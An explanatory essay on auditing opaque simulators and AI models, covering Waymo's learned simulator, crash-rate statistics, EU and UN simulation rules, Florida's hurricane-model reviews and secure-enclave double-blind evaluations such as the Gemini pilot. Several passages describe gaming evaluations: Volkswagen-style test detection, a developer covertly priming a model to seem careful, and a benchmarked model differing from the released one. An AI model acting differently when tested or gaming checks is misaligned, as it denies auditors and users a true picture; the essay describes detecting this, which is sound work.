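### A simulator that learned from video

Engineers built older driving simulators largely from explicit rules and recorded drives. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates the scene (Waymo, 2026). It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned to produce interactive 3D environments by training on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce camera images and the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers can change the road layout, traffic or weather, partly by typing a request, and can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation.

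Waymo shows its car meeting a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac, and points out that the model can produce situations its fleet has never observed. This makes the tool useful but also hard to validate, because nobody has a recording of an elephant on the road to compare with the simulated lidar. The announcement emphasises realism and gives no measurements of accuracy. A scene can look right to a person and still contain laser reflections that no real elephant would produce, and the driving software responds to those reflections.

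Waymo also uses the model to ask "what if" questions, such as whether the car could safely have driven more confidently when it chose to yield. An error here would be especially harmful, because if the simulated drivers are a little too patient, the simulations will make bolder driving look safer than it is, and that mistake will carry over to real streets. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), the company expects the model to help it expand into more markets, where drivers may behave differently from those in its existing data.

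An auditor can still test such a simulator indirectly, for example by choosing real but unusual recorded events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way, and keeping them out of the model's training data. The owner then generates the same events from a description, and the auditor compares how the driving software reacts to the real and generated versions. If it brakes at 60 metres in one and 35 in the other, the simulator is not ready for testing responses to wrong-way drivers. If the reactions match, the simulated elephant becomes more believable, but this doesn't prove it is accurate. Removing events from Genie 3's training videos would be much harder, since Waymo would need Google DeepMind to retrain the model. The auditor should at least find out whether those videos included similar events.

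### What public crash records can settle

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. Anyone can download the reports, count a company's crashes and see when and where they happened and whether anyone was hurt. The reporting rules change over time, which makes counts from different periods harder to compare. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew the programme for three years with changes that reduce the reporting burden. If fewer crashes have to be reported, the count will fall even if the cars are no safer.

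Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, and Waymo publishes its own. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reported in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (2023) that the company's driverless cars had 0.41 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, against 2.78 for human drivers in the same areas. Over 7.1 million miles, that rate means 3 crashes, when human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance. With only 3 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.09 to 1.2 per million miles, but even 1.2 is less than half the human figure. The human figure is also an estimate, because people don't report every crash to the police.

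So outsiders can check a claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do, and the evidence for it is good. But they can't use these records to check the simulator. The reports don't include near misses or hard braking, and companies can ask NHTSA to keep the software version and the description of a crash confidential. More importantly, nobody outside Waymo knows what the simulator predicted. A fleet could have an excellent record even if its simulator was poor, perhaps because careful road testing caught the errors.

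To test the simulator, an auditor needs its predictions before the outcomes are known. Waymo, for instance, could give an auditor its predicted rates of hard braking and minor contacts for a new city before its cars drive there. The auditor would compare these with the actual rates from the first months of service and could publish the size of the error without revealing any code.

### Whether a gap is more than chance

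Crashes are too rare for most such comparisons, so the auditor would count more frequent events that tend to precede them. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists European Commission research on how well such warning signs work, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in human-driven cars. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision with 0.832. The score is the chance that a random crash looks more dangerous on that measure than a random stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both measures are useful, but self-driving cars may crash in different ways than people do, so an auditor should check the link again on data from self-driving cars.

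Suppose a simulator predicts 40 hard-braking events over a route and 58 occur. A Poisson model describes independent events that happen at a steady average rate, and its standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. Here that is √40 ≈ 6.3, so the gap of 18 is about 2.8 standard deviations. If the simulator were right, 58 or more events would occur in only about one in 230 such tests.

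That looks like strong evidence against the simulator if hard-braking events are independent and the prediction is exact, but both assumptions need checking. Hard braking tends to cluster because one rainstorm or traffic jam can cause ten events, and clustering makes counts vary more than the Poisson model allows. If the owner got the prediction of 40 from a single simulated drive, another might have given 48.

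| Assumption | Standard deviation of the gap | Gap of 18, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent events, exact prediction | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Clustered events (twice the Poisson variance), exact prediction | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| Independent events, prediction from one simulated drive | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| Clustered events, prediction from one simulated drive | 14.0 | 1.3 |

The owner can nearly eliminate the uncertainty in the prediction by simulating the route a hundred times and averaging the results. To measure clustering, the auditor can split the real driving into days and see how much the daily counts vary. They should do both before comparing the prediction with the real counts, because an owner who has just seen a bad result will be tempted to blame it on clustering.

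Passing this test is weak evidence when there are few events. If the true rate is 10 percent above the prediction, the auditor needs about 800 predicted events to have an 80 percent chance of noticing, which means driving the route 20 times. Matching totals can also hide errors that cancel out. A simulator that predicts 30 events at junctions and 10 on motorways gets the total right even if the real numbers are 10 and 30. The auditor should also compare the counts by road type, weather and time of day, choosing the categories in advance so that neither side can choose a split that suits it after seeing the results.

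### How far to drive without an event

Some events are so serious that the auditor hopes to see none. If they occur at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without an event, the auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming a rate below one per million miles at that confidence takes about three million event-free miles. If an event occurs, the test needs more miles.

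| Events seen | Miles needed to confirm fewer than one per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |

A good car will often fail the shortest version of the test. If it averages one event per two million miles, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing three million miles without an event.

Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same formula to traffic deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. Waymo's fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles by February 2026. The formula assumes a constant death rate, but a fleet's rate may change over that distance if its software is updated every few weeks.

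Waymo drives billions of virtual miles, but three million event-free miles in a simulator limit the event rate only inside that simulator. They support a claim about real roads to the extent that someone has validated the simulator for that kind of event, which takes real events. The same formula applies to the 52 simulated crashes that Waymo's software avoided when it took the role of the driver who might have started them. Even with a perfect simulator, 52 successes out of 52 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent.

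### The EU's credibility assessment

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell a vehicle type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles such as shuttles that stay within a set area and cars that park themselves. It lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they first show that the simulation is credible. In the 2022 text, the assessment has roughly these steps:

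| Step | What the manufacturer must do | Where an auditor should look harder |
|---|---|---|
| Manage versions | Store every version that produced certification data, and trace each result to its version | Whether the stored version really produced the results |
| Show competence | Document the skills of the people who validate and use the simulator | The authority may not substitute its own judgement of their expertise |
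| Trace the data | Document the data behind validation, their quality, and how calibration worked | No explicit rule keeps calibration and validation data apart |
| Define the scope | State the purpose, assumptions and limits, and justify the tolerated gap between simulation and reality | The manufacturer proposes the tolerance |
| Verify | Look for coding faults, estimate numerical errors, and find the inputs that affect the results most | Rare combinations of inputs |
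| Validate | Compare simulation and reality on chosen measures, such as detection rates or the moment when braking begins | The manufacturer also chooses the scenarios |
| Quantify uncertainty | Carry the uncertainty in inputs, parameters and model structure through to the result, and add safety margins | Errors that all the owner's models share |

The scrutiny each tool gets depends on how badly a mistake in it could hurt someone and how much the safety case relies on it. The manufacturer collects everything in a "simulation handbook". The authority assesses the documents and may also run physical tests of the complete tool.

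The final result is an "envelope" of conditions within which the simulator counts as evidence. This limit is appropriate because a simulator that is good for dry motorways may be useless for snowy villages. However, the manufacturer sets most of the criteria for success. An authority that only reads the handbook could approve a simulator that met a loose tolerance on easy scenarios, tested with data already used to calibrate it. The authority would do better to insist on new data and pick some of the scenarios itself.

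Applying these rules to a learned simulator such as Waymo's would raise two further difficulties. The first is inspection. The regulation requires a simulator with random elements to be able to repeat a run exactly, and requires the manufacturer to measure how much its results vary. Both are possible with a generative model if its owner stores the random numbers and the exact software, but nobody can inspect the model's equations for the physics of, say, an elephant. The second is that a manufacturer using another organisation's product has to explain why it trusts that product. Many manufacturers will rely on specialist vendors and may know little more about the vendor's code than the auditor does.

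The regulation has two safeguards against a bad simulator. First, approval may not rest on simulation alone, and the authority has to conduct or witness real tests. These include, where relevant, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. An auditor could learn more from these tests by having the manufacturer simulate each one first and hand over the prediction. Second, after approval, the manufacturer must report every year on safety-related events per hour or kilometre, and show that these rates are consistent with the performance assessed before launch. It must report serious crashes without delay. The reports go to the authorities and the Commission, so the public may never learn how accurate the simulations were.

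### The UN rules in late 2026

The United Nations has adopted a similar approach for a much larger group of countries. On June 24, 2026, its forum for vehicle regulations approved two texts that *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two because countries belong to different treaties, and neither binds manufacturers everywhere yet.

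- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its safety standards in the coming years. As NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of such a regulation, and can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.
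- UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated July 30, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

In March, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe) and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the draft required periodic independent audits, internal and external.

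For simulation, the process under the UN rules runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer documents the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. A June proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) added a paragraph to this effect.
2. It lists its assumptions and sources of uncertainty and estimates the numerical errors.
3. It compares simulated results with physical tests and explains any discrepancies.
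4. It links each simulation to the safety claim that the simulation supports.
5. An assessor chooses further scenarios to confirm the claims, on a track, on the road or in simulation.
6. The manufacturer monitors the vehicles after they go into service.

The second, third and fourth steps follow London's summary of the draft in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and gains if manufacturers feel obliged to buy better ones. He notes that the draft sets no required accuracy, only an expectation that quality be in proportion to the risk, probably because a simulator's accuracy depends so much on how its user configures it. He also says rFpro has "fully validated" its simulated fog and lighting against theoretical data. By the EU's definitions that is closer to verification, because agreement with a theory of fog shows that the code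 is right but not that the theory describes a real foggy road. For its camera model, rFpro also used experimental data.

The assessor's confirmatory tests are the weakest point. According to a European Commission paper from April (also listed by GlobalAutoRegs), the assessor may run these tests virtually if they fall within the scope of the simulation tools. But a virtual test in the manufacturer's own simulator would repeat any error in that simulator. It could reveal that a car handles a new scenario badly, but not that the simulator models wet roads incorrectly.

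Regulators know the work is unfinished. A guidance document on interpreting the rules is due for adoption in March 2027, and a new group has until January 2029 to draft amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has pointed out that Regulation No. 185 lacks provisions for assessing some of its requirements. Japan wants the group to consider cars that use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions, because their behaviour is hard to reproduce and explain. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

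Waymo's main fleet is in the United States, where no credibility assessment of this kind currently applies to it. NHTSA is still collecting comments on new voluntary guidance until July 2027.

### Florida's inspections of hurricane simulators

Florida has inspected private companies' simulators since the 1990s. Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, partly because they had based their prices on a few decades of mild losses. Insurers then turned to simulators that generate many thousands of years of imaginary storms and average the damage to each insured house. The simulators produced higher prices, and neither homeowners nor regulators could examine how they worked. In 1995 the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to decide which simulators insurers could use to justify their prices.

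The Commission has 12 members, including experts in statistics, meteorology, computing and structural engineering as well as the state's insurance consumer advocate. A review goes like this:

1. The Commission publishes standards in six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability (how wind damages buildings), actuarial and computing. It revises them regularly.
2. The modelling company submits a long public document that explains how its simulator meets each standard, with completed forms that show its results.
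3. A "professional team" of outside specialists spends several days at the company's offices. They read code and data, question the staff and ask for extra runs.
4. The team reports which standards it could verify.
5. The Commission discusses trade secrets with the company in a closed session, which state law allows but requires the Commission to record.
6. The members vote in public on whether the simulator meets the standards. It has to meet all of them.

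The standards cover all three ways a simulator can be wrong. Reviewers check the code and how the company tests it. Companies have to compare their simulated storms and losses with historical ones, using claims from more than one insurer. They also have to report the damage their simulator predicts for an invented storm whose wind speeds the Commission specifies. Because every company gets the same storm, the Commission can compare simulators whose code it cannot publish.

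Some of the tests need no hurricane data. For example, expected losses must not rise when the homeowner agrees to pay a larger share of each claim, or when a house has stronger construction. An auditor could similarly check that a driving simulator does not shorten the stopping distance when the only change is a wetter road.

Florida's process works because the law gives companies a reason to cooperate. An insurer can't use a simulator in a Florida price filing unless the Commission has accepted it, so a company that refuses the inspection loses that business. Most AI auditors have no such leverage. The public can also see the submissions and the team's reports, as well as the votes.

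Acceptance shows only that a simulator meets the standards, and two accepted simulators can still estimate very different losses for the same house. There are also few historical hurricanes, and companies calibrate their simulators on the same ones that reviewers use to test them, so a good match with the past is weaker evidence than it seems. Critics also object to the closed sessions because homeowners' premiums rest partly on evidence they can't see. In partial response, Florida paid Florida International University to build a public hurricane model, which the Commission first accepted in 2007.

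The Commission's authority is also limited to price filings. In 2006 the modelling company RMS replaced its long-run average of hurricane activity with a five-year forecast based on expert opinion, which raised expected losses in Florida and nearby states by about 40 percent. Insurers still had to use the long-run version in their Florida filings, but reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurers, could set their prices using the forecast, and insurers had to pay those prices. The *Sarasota Herald-Tribune* later reported that the forecast came from a short meeting of four scientists. An auditor who approves one version of a simulator should therefore find out which version the owner uses for important decisions.

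No hurricane hit Florida from 2006 to 2015. That decade looks like a clear failure of the forecast, and it would have misled anyone who applied the 3/*n* rule. Ten event-free years give an upper limit of 0.3 hurricanes a year, but the average since 1851 is about 0.7, and nine hurricanes hit the state from 2016 to 2024. At a constant rate of 0.7 a year, the chance that a particular decade has no hurricanes is only about 1 in 1,100, although a long record contains many decades in which this could happen. Hurricane activity also rises and falls over time, so the rate was probably never constant.

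Traffic changes too, but self-driving fleets produce hard-braking events every day, so an auditor can gather enough outcomes to test a driving simulator in months, while a hurricane modeller would need decades. An authority could adapt Florida's invented-storm test by sending every manufacturer the same hundred traffic scenarios, collecting their predictions, and then staging ten of the scenarios, chosen at random, on a test track. Manufacturers would keep their code private, and the authority could publish how far each simulator's predictions were from what the cars did.

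## Running a test when both sides keep secrets

Florida's reviewers can read a hurricane simulator's code because its owner would lose business by refusing. A developer may refuse to give its model to an auditor without that leverage, and the auditor may have a test it wants to keep secret from the developer. Usually the developer keeps its model private, and the auditor sends the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can see them.

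To keep the questions private, the auditor would have to run the model on its own machines. That requires a copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which an outside tester received a leading model's weights to protect a test.

Testing a model through its developer's service can leak a lot of test data. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of published research in which 42 percent of the papers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, under terms that didn't rule out training on it. That data came to 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

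### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty with sets. Let *I*ₘ be all the information that the model's owner has, and *I*ₑ all that the auditor has. Information includes files such as weights, knowledge of how someone does things, and assurances. Each side has a private set that it wants to keep from the other, *P*ₘ ⊂ *I*ₘ and *P*ₑ ⊂ *I*ₑ. Each also has a set of things that it needs from the other, *R*ₘ ⊂ *I*ₑ and *R*ₑ ⊂ *I*ₘ. They have a mutual privacy problem if

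*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅.

The auditor and the owner each need something that the other wants to keep private.

An auditor needs the model to run the test. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the developer wants assurance that the auditor is staying within agreed limits and protecting whatever it receives. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the test, but watching reveals the questions to the developer.

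The auditor has to use the weights but doesn't have to read them, and the developer has to know what the auditor's program can do but doesn't have to see the questions. If a machine lets each side use the other's secret without reading it, the sets in the definition no longer overlap. This won't work for every audit. For example, someone looking for harmful material in training data has to read some of the data, because they can't anticipate all of that material when writing a program.

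Bucknall and colleagues think auditors should sometimes keep their methods and metrics private too. They point to Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the US emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need to detect one. This secrecy is compatible with publishing a test's design, because the auditor can still hide the exact procedure, which is what Volkswagen exploited.

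### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Trask and colleagues describe a test in an enclave roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
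2. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything that the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Anyone who examines the memory from outside finds only scrambled data.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, which changes if the software does. This is called measurement. Each layer measures the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that runs the test.
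4. The chip signs the hashes and issues a report, called an attestation. Each party supplies a fresh random number that has to appear in the report, so nobody can pass off an old one. The report also contains a key for an encrypted connection to that particular enclave.
5. Each party compares the hashes with the ones it expects. A hash alone reveals that the software is fixed, but not what it does. The parties therefore want reproducible builds, which means that anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical file with the same hash.
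6. The parties upload the model, the questions and their code through encrypted connections. Each reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
7. The enclave sends the result to whichever party they agreed on, and shuts down.

Either party can rent the machine, and the only extra power the renter gains is the ability to switch the enclave off. Both still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the lowest layers of software are closed. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection.

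The last step needs care because a result can give away a secret. Suppose the enclave releases only the number of questions, out of 400, that the model got right. That number has 401 possible values, so it carries less than 9 bits. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has 128 billion bits, far too many to smuggle out in a score. The questions are much easier to leak, because the full text of an answer often makes the question obvious. An auditor should therefore insist that the developer doesn't receive the answers. But then the developer can't check the marking, and has to trust the auditor or agree on a marking program in advance.

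### Code that neither side will show

Computer scientists often explain this kind of computation with the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. With an enclave, they can both read a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and send in their figures.

An AI test is harder because the programs can be secret too. A developer's code for running its model and an auditor's code for marking answers may both contain trade secrets. But neither side wants to approve a program it can't read, since the program might leak the secrets of whoever approved it.

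Trask and colleagues propose hiding only parts of the code and restricting what those parts can do. All such code is built from publicly known elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that can't send anything over a network. The parties agree on a list of permitted operations, and a program called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden passages use nothing else. The auditor can then approve code it can't read, knowing that the code can't leak the questions.

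This protects the questions, but it doesn't show that the hidden code runs the model in the normal way. A developer could, for instance, use permitted operations to add an instruction to every prompt telling the model to be especially careful. The auditor can test for this by putting some questions that it doesn't mind revealing to both the model in the enclave and the version on sale. Suppose it uses 200, and the model in the enclave gets 90 percent right while the public version gets 75. The standard error of the difference is

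√(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.75 × 0.25/200) = 0.037,

so the gap of 15 points is about four standard errors, and the developer has something to explain. A developer that knew which questions the auditor would reveal could defeat this check, so the auditor should mix them in with the secret ones.

### The 2024 trial

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, rehearsed a test in which both sides keep secrets with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving files and computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4 percent, and the participants spent the rest writing and approving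 the computation.

Each side also revealed more than it would want to in a real test. The institute could see the model's architecture, and Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*).

Beers and Toner also describe a simpler project in which only one side had secrets. The French video platform Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data so they could write their program. Dailymotion then approved the program and ran it on the real data. The researchers found that the site's algorithm didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

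In all of OpenMined's projects up to that point, the owner could refuse any question. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require owners to cooperate with important research. An enclave doesn't remove the power to refuse, since it runs a test only with the developer's approval. A private auditor should therefore have the contract list the grounds on which the developer may withhold approval.

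### The Gemini pilot

The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in the summer of 2026. The auditor, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from Google DeepMind. AVERI is a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, who also led the work on assurance levels. Google announced the test on August 27 in a post titled *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), and *Double Blind Evals* gives the technical details.

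The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They were from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted Gemini's answers and had its own staff grade them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

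Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with a private set of prompts designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues give few other details about that test.

In AVERI's test, the enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 graphics chip. Trask and colleagues give the computing overhead as less than 5 percent, but they took this figure from Nvidia and didn't measure it in the pilot. Rajore and colleagues measured the overhead on an H100 and found that the enclave added 1 percent to the running time of Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It added 18 percent for the much smaller BERT, but this was only a quarter of a millisecond per sample. They timed just ten samples for each model, but the result supports Nvidia's figure for models of a useful size.

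The paper shows that such a test is possible but reports no scores. It doesn't give the number of prompts or how often Gemini's answers were unsafe, so the public can't tell from it whether the model is safe. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale measurements. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

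"Double-blind" here means only that each side hid its secrets from the other. The term could mislead readers who know it from medicine, where neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which treatment. AVERI knew whose model it was grading, so the method doesn't protect against a grader who favours or dislikes Google.

### How far AVERI still had to trust Google

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of their design in several ways. Google's code for running Gemini includes proprietary operations, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew and accepted that it therefore couldn't inspect all the code, and that syft-restrict couldn't restrict all of it to the list of permitted operations.

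The enclave's operating system also lacked a reproducible build. Its source code is open, but each build includes private signing keys, so AVERI couldn't compile the code and match the expected hashes that Google publishes. Outsiders have, however, validated the build process. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter more because enclaves are meant to protect customers from an untrustworthy cloud provider, and in the pilot Google provided the cloud, vouched for the enclave, and owned the model AVERI was testing. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is stronger than the evidence supports. The arrangement protects well against accidents, such as a log of prompts ending up in training data, but less well against a company determined to cheat, although nothing suggests that Google did.

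An auditor could reduce this dependence by using a cloud that doesn't belong to the developer. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's Azure, and Microsoft and Nvidia verified the enclave. The parties could have chosen a different verifier, since anyone can run a verification service.

The people who assessed the pilot also ran it. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the others work for OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons or the Singapore institute. The lead author is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined, whose software the pilot used. The team was candid about the gaps, but before using the setup, an auditor with dangerous test questions should want a security team with no stake in the method to try to break it.

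Even a well-run enclave can have weaknesses. Some earlier enclaves leaked information through side effects of their computations, and others failed when someone disturbed the hardware. If a chip's secret numbers leak, its attestations can no longer be trusted. Auditors can refuse machines with firmware older than a version they consider safe, but they can't rule out an unreported flaw.

Model size is another obstacle. The pilot fitted on one graphics chip, but the largest models need many, and the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model. Trask and colleagues plan to try encrypted clusters next. They name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, which is consistent with the timings from 2024. NIST is working with OpenMined's software and intends to use what it learns in voluntary standards. If those standards included a template contract and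 a list of permitted operations, each new audit would take much less negotiation.

### Contracts, intermediaries and cryptography

The cheapest alternative is a contract in which the developer promises not to log the questions. Some developers already offer certain customers "zero data retention". Bucknall and colleagues find it unclear whether outside testers get these terms, or whether anyone could verify that a developer keeps to them. The auditor can sue over a breach only if it discovers the breach.

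A trusted third party can hold both secrets, much as NIST does in its face recognition tests. This needs no special technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides have to agree on a third party that is neutral and can keep the weights safe.

Secure multi-party computation needs no third party. The developer and the auditor each use their own computer, exchange scrambled messages, and learn only the final result. Rajore and colleagues compared this with the other methods by running Llama 2 7B on a language test of 5,153 samples. At the speeds they measured, the whole test would take 4.6 minutes on a third party's machine, about the same in an enclave, and 17.6 hours with multi-party computation. The computers would also exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data. Both sides must know the model's architecture, and the fastest versions assume that both follow the protocol.

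Zero-knowledge proofs address a different worry, that the developer is lying about a score. Such a proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), the developer publishes the test results, a hash of the model's weights, and a proof that a model with that hash produced the results. Customers can later get a similar proof with each answer and check that the hash is the same.

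A commit-and-reveal protocol only stops people from changing a score after they commit to it, whereas a zero-knowledge proof of the score ties it to a particular model. Such a proof could have shown that Meta's Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena wasn't the released model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls the general idea "verifiable testing", in which the developer's proof must also cover the declared test data and the scoring procedure.

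Bucknall and colleagues found that earlier proposals for audits with zero-knowledge proofs protected the model but not the test. In these audits, the developer runs the test and therefore sees the questions. The proofs also take a lot of computing, and in 2024 researchers could produce them only for fairly small language models.

| Method | Main cost | Who else can read the auditor's questions | What it proves |
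|---|---|---|---|
| Contract against logging | Legal work | The developer | Nothing, though the auditor can sue over a leak it discovers |
| Trusted third party | Finding one | The third party | Nothing beyond that party's word |
| Secure enclave | Code review and legal work | Nobody, if the hardware and software are sound | Which software ran |
| Multi-party computation | About 230 times the computing time | Nobody | That the result follows from both sides' inputs, if both are honest |
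| Zero-knowledge proof | Heavy computing | The developer | That a stated model produced a stated score |

An auditor who can write new questions cheaply should probably use a contract and retire the questions after one test, because a later leak would then do little harm. An enclave is worth the extra work if the questions are dangerous, or if they are so expensive to write, as FrontierMath's problems are, that the auditor has to reuse them.

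### When the developer owns the test

The same technology could let outsiders use evaluators that belong to developers. Rajore and colleagues suggest that companies could test their models on each other's private benchmarks without revealing either. Google could load its data-centre simulator into an enclave, along with workloads that AlphaEvolve's search never used. An auditor could then load several scheduling rules, including simple ones, and both Google and the auditor would learn how much capacity each rule left stranded. Google would keep its simulator and workloads private, and outsiders would get their first independent comparison of the rules.

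The auditor would also have to know that this was the simulator behind Google's original claim. An attestation can include the simulator's hash, but this helps only if Google recorded a hash when it made the claim. From now on, developers could publish a hash of the evaluator alongside every score that depends on it. This takes almost no effort and reveals nothing about the code, but it would let a later auditor detect a substitution.

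### What the hardware cannot check

At best, these methods establish that a given test produced a given score on a given model, not that the test measures what its name suggests. If someone had run the faulty phone-number check in an enclave, Haiku and Fable would still have tied, and the attestation would have been valid. Running FrontierMath in an enclave would not have revealed its faulty problems either.

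Hiding the questions from the developer can even make such faults harder to find, because the developer can't complain about a question it never sees. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it could have helped an early audit of one of its models find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the auditor's approach. They propose giving auditors more information about the model. They accept that auditors may then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but think the added independence may be worth it.

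Someone other than the auditor still has to check the questions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a body that accredits auditors. Reviewers could also read a random sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement, after confirming that the file has the same hash as the one the enclave used. In the Gemini pilot, such reviewers could have graded 60 of the model's answers and counted how often they disagreed with AVERI. They would also have had to judge whether the prompts about self-harm resemble what people in distress actually write, which an attestation can't show.

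## Judging whether owner-only optimisation harms competition

An enclave could let outsiders run a developer's simulator without reading it, but only with the developer's consent. If the developer refuses, courts can use competition law to make a powerful company share what it owns, but they do this rarely, and to protect competition rather than to help auditors. An analyst therefore has to show that keeping an evaluator closed harms competition, not just that it frustrates people who want access.

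### How a private evaluator becomes an advantage

Owner-only optimisation means improving a system against an evaluator that only the evaluator's owner can run. Google did this with AlphaEvolve, scoring candidate scheduling rules on its own data-centre simulator. A rival without an equally good evaluator has to search with a less accurate one, and extra computing power does little to make up for the difference.

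Suppose the savings from candidate designs have a standard deviation *σ* of 1 percent of running costs, and an evaluator's scores have a correlation *ρ* with the true savings. If scores and savings are jointly normal, the top scorer among *N* candidates will save on average *ρ* × *σ* × *c*(*N*) more than a typical candidate. The factor *c*(*N*), used earlier for the best of many test scores, is 1.54 for 10 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000.

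| Who searches | Correlation *ρ* | Candidates | Average extra saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, with an accurate simulator | 0.9 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| Owner, with an accurate simulator | 0.9 | 10 | 1.4% |
| Rival, with a crude public measure | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

The owner gains more from scoring 10 candidates than the rival does from scoring 1,000. To match the owner's 2.9 percent, the rival would have to score more than 10²¹ candidates. The numbers would differ in real searches, which build on their best earlier candidates, but a search guided by a bad measure still tends to find designs that do well on that measure rather than on what matters.

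The rival also can't disprove the owner's claims. If the owner advertises a saving of 3 percent, a rival with a better design has no way to show on the same measure that its design is better, and customers who can't compare the two may choose the better-known company.

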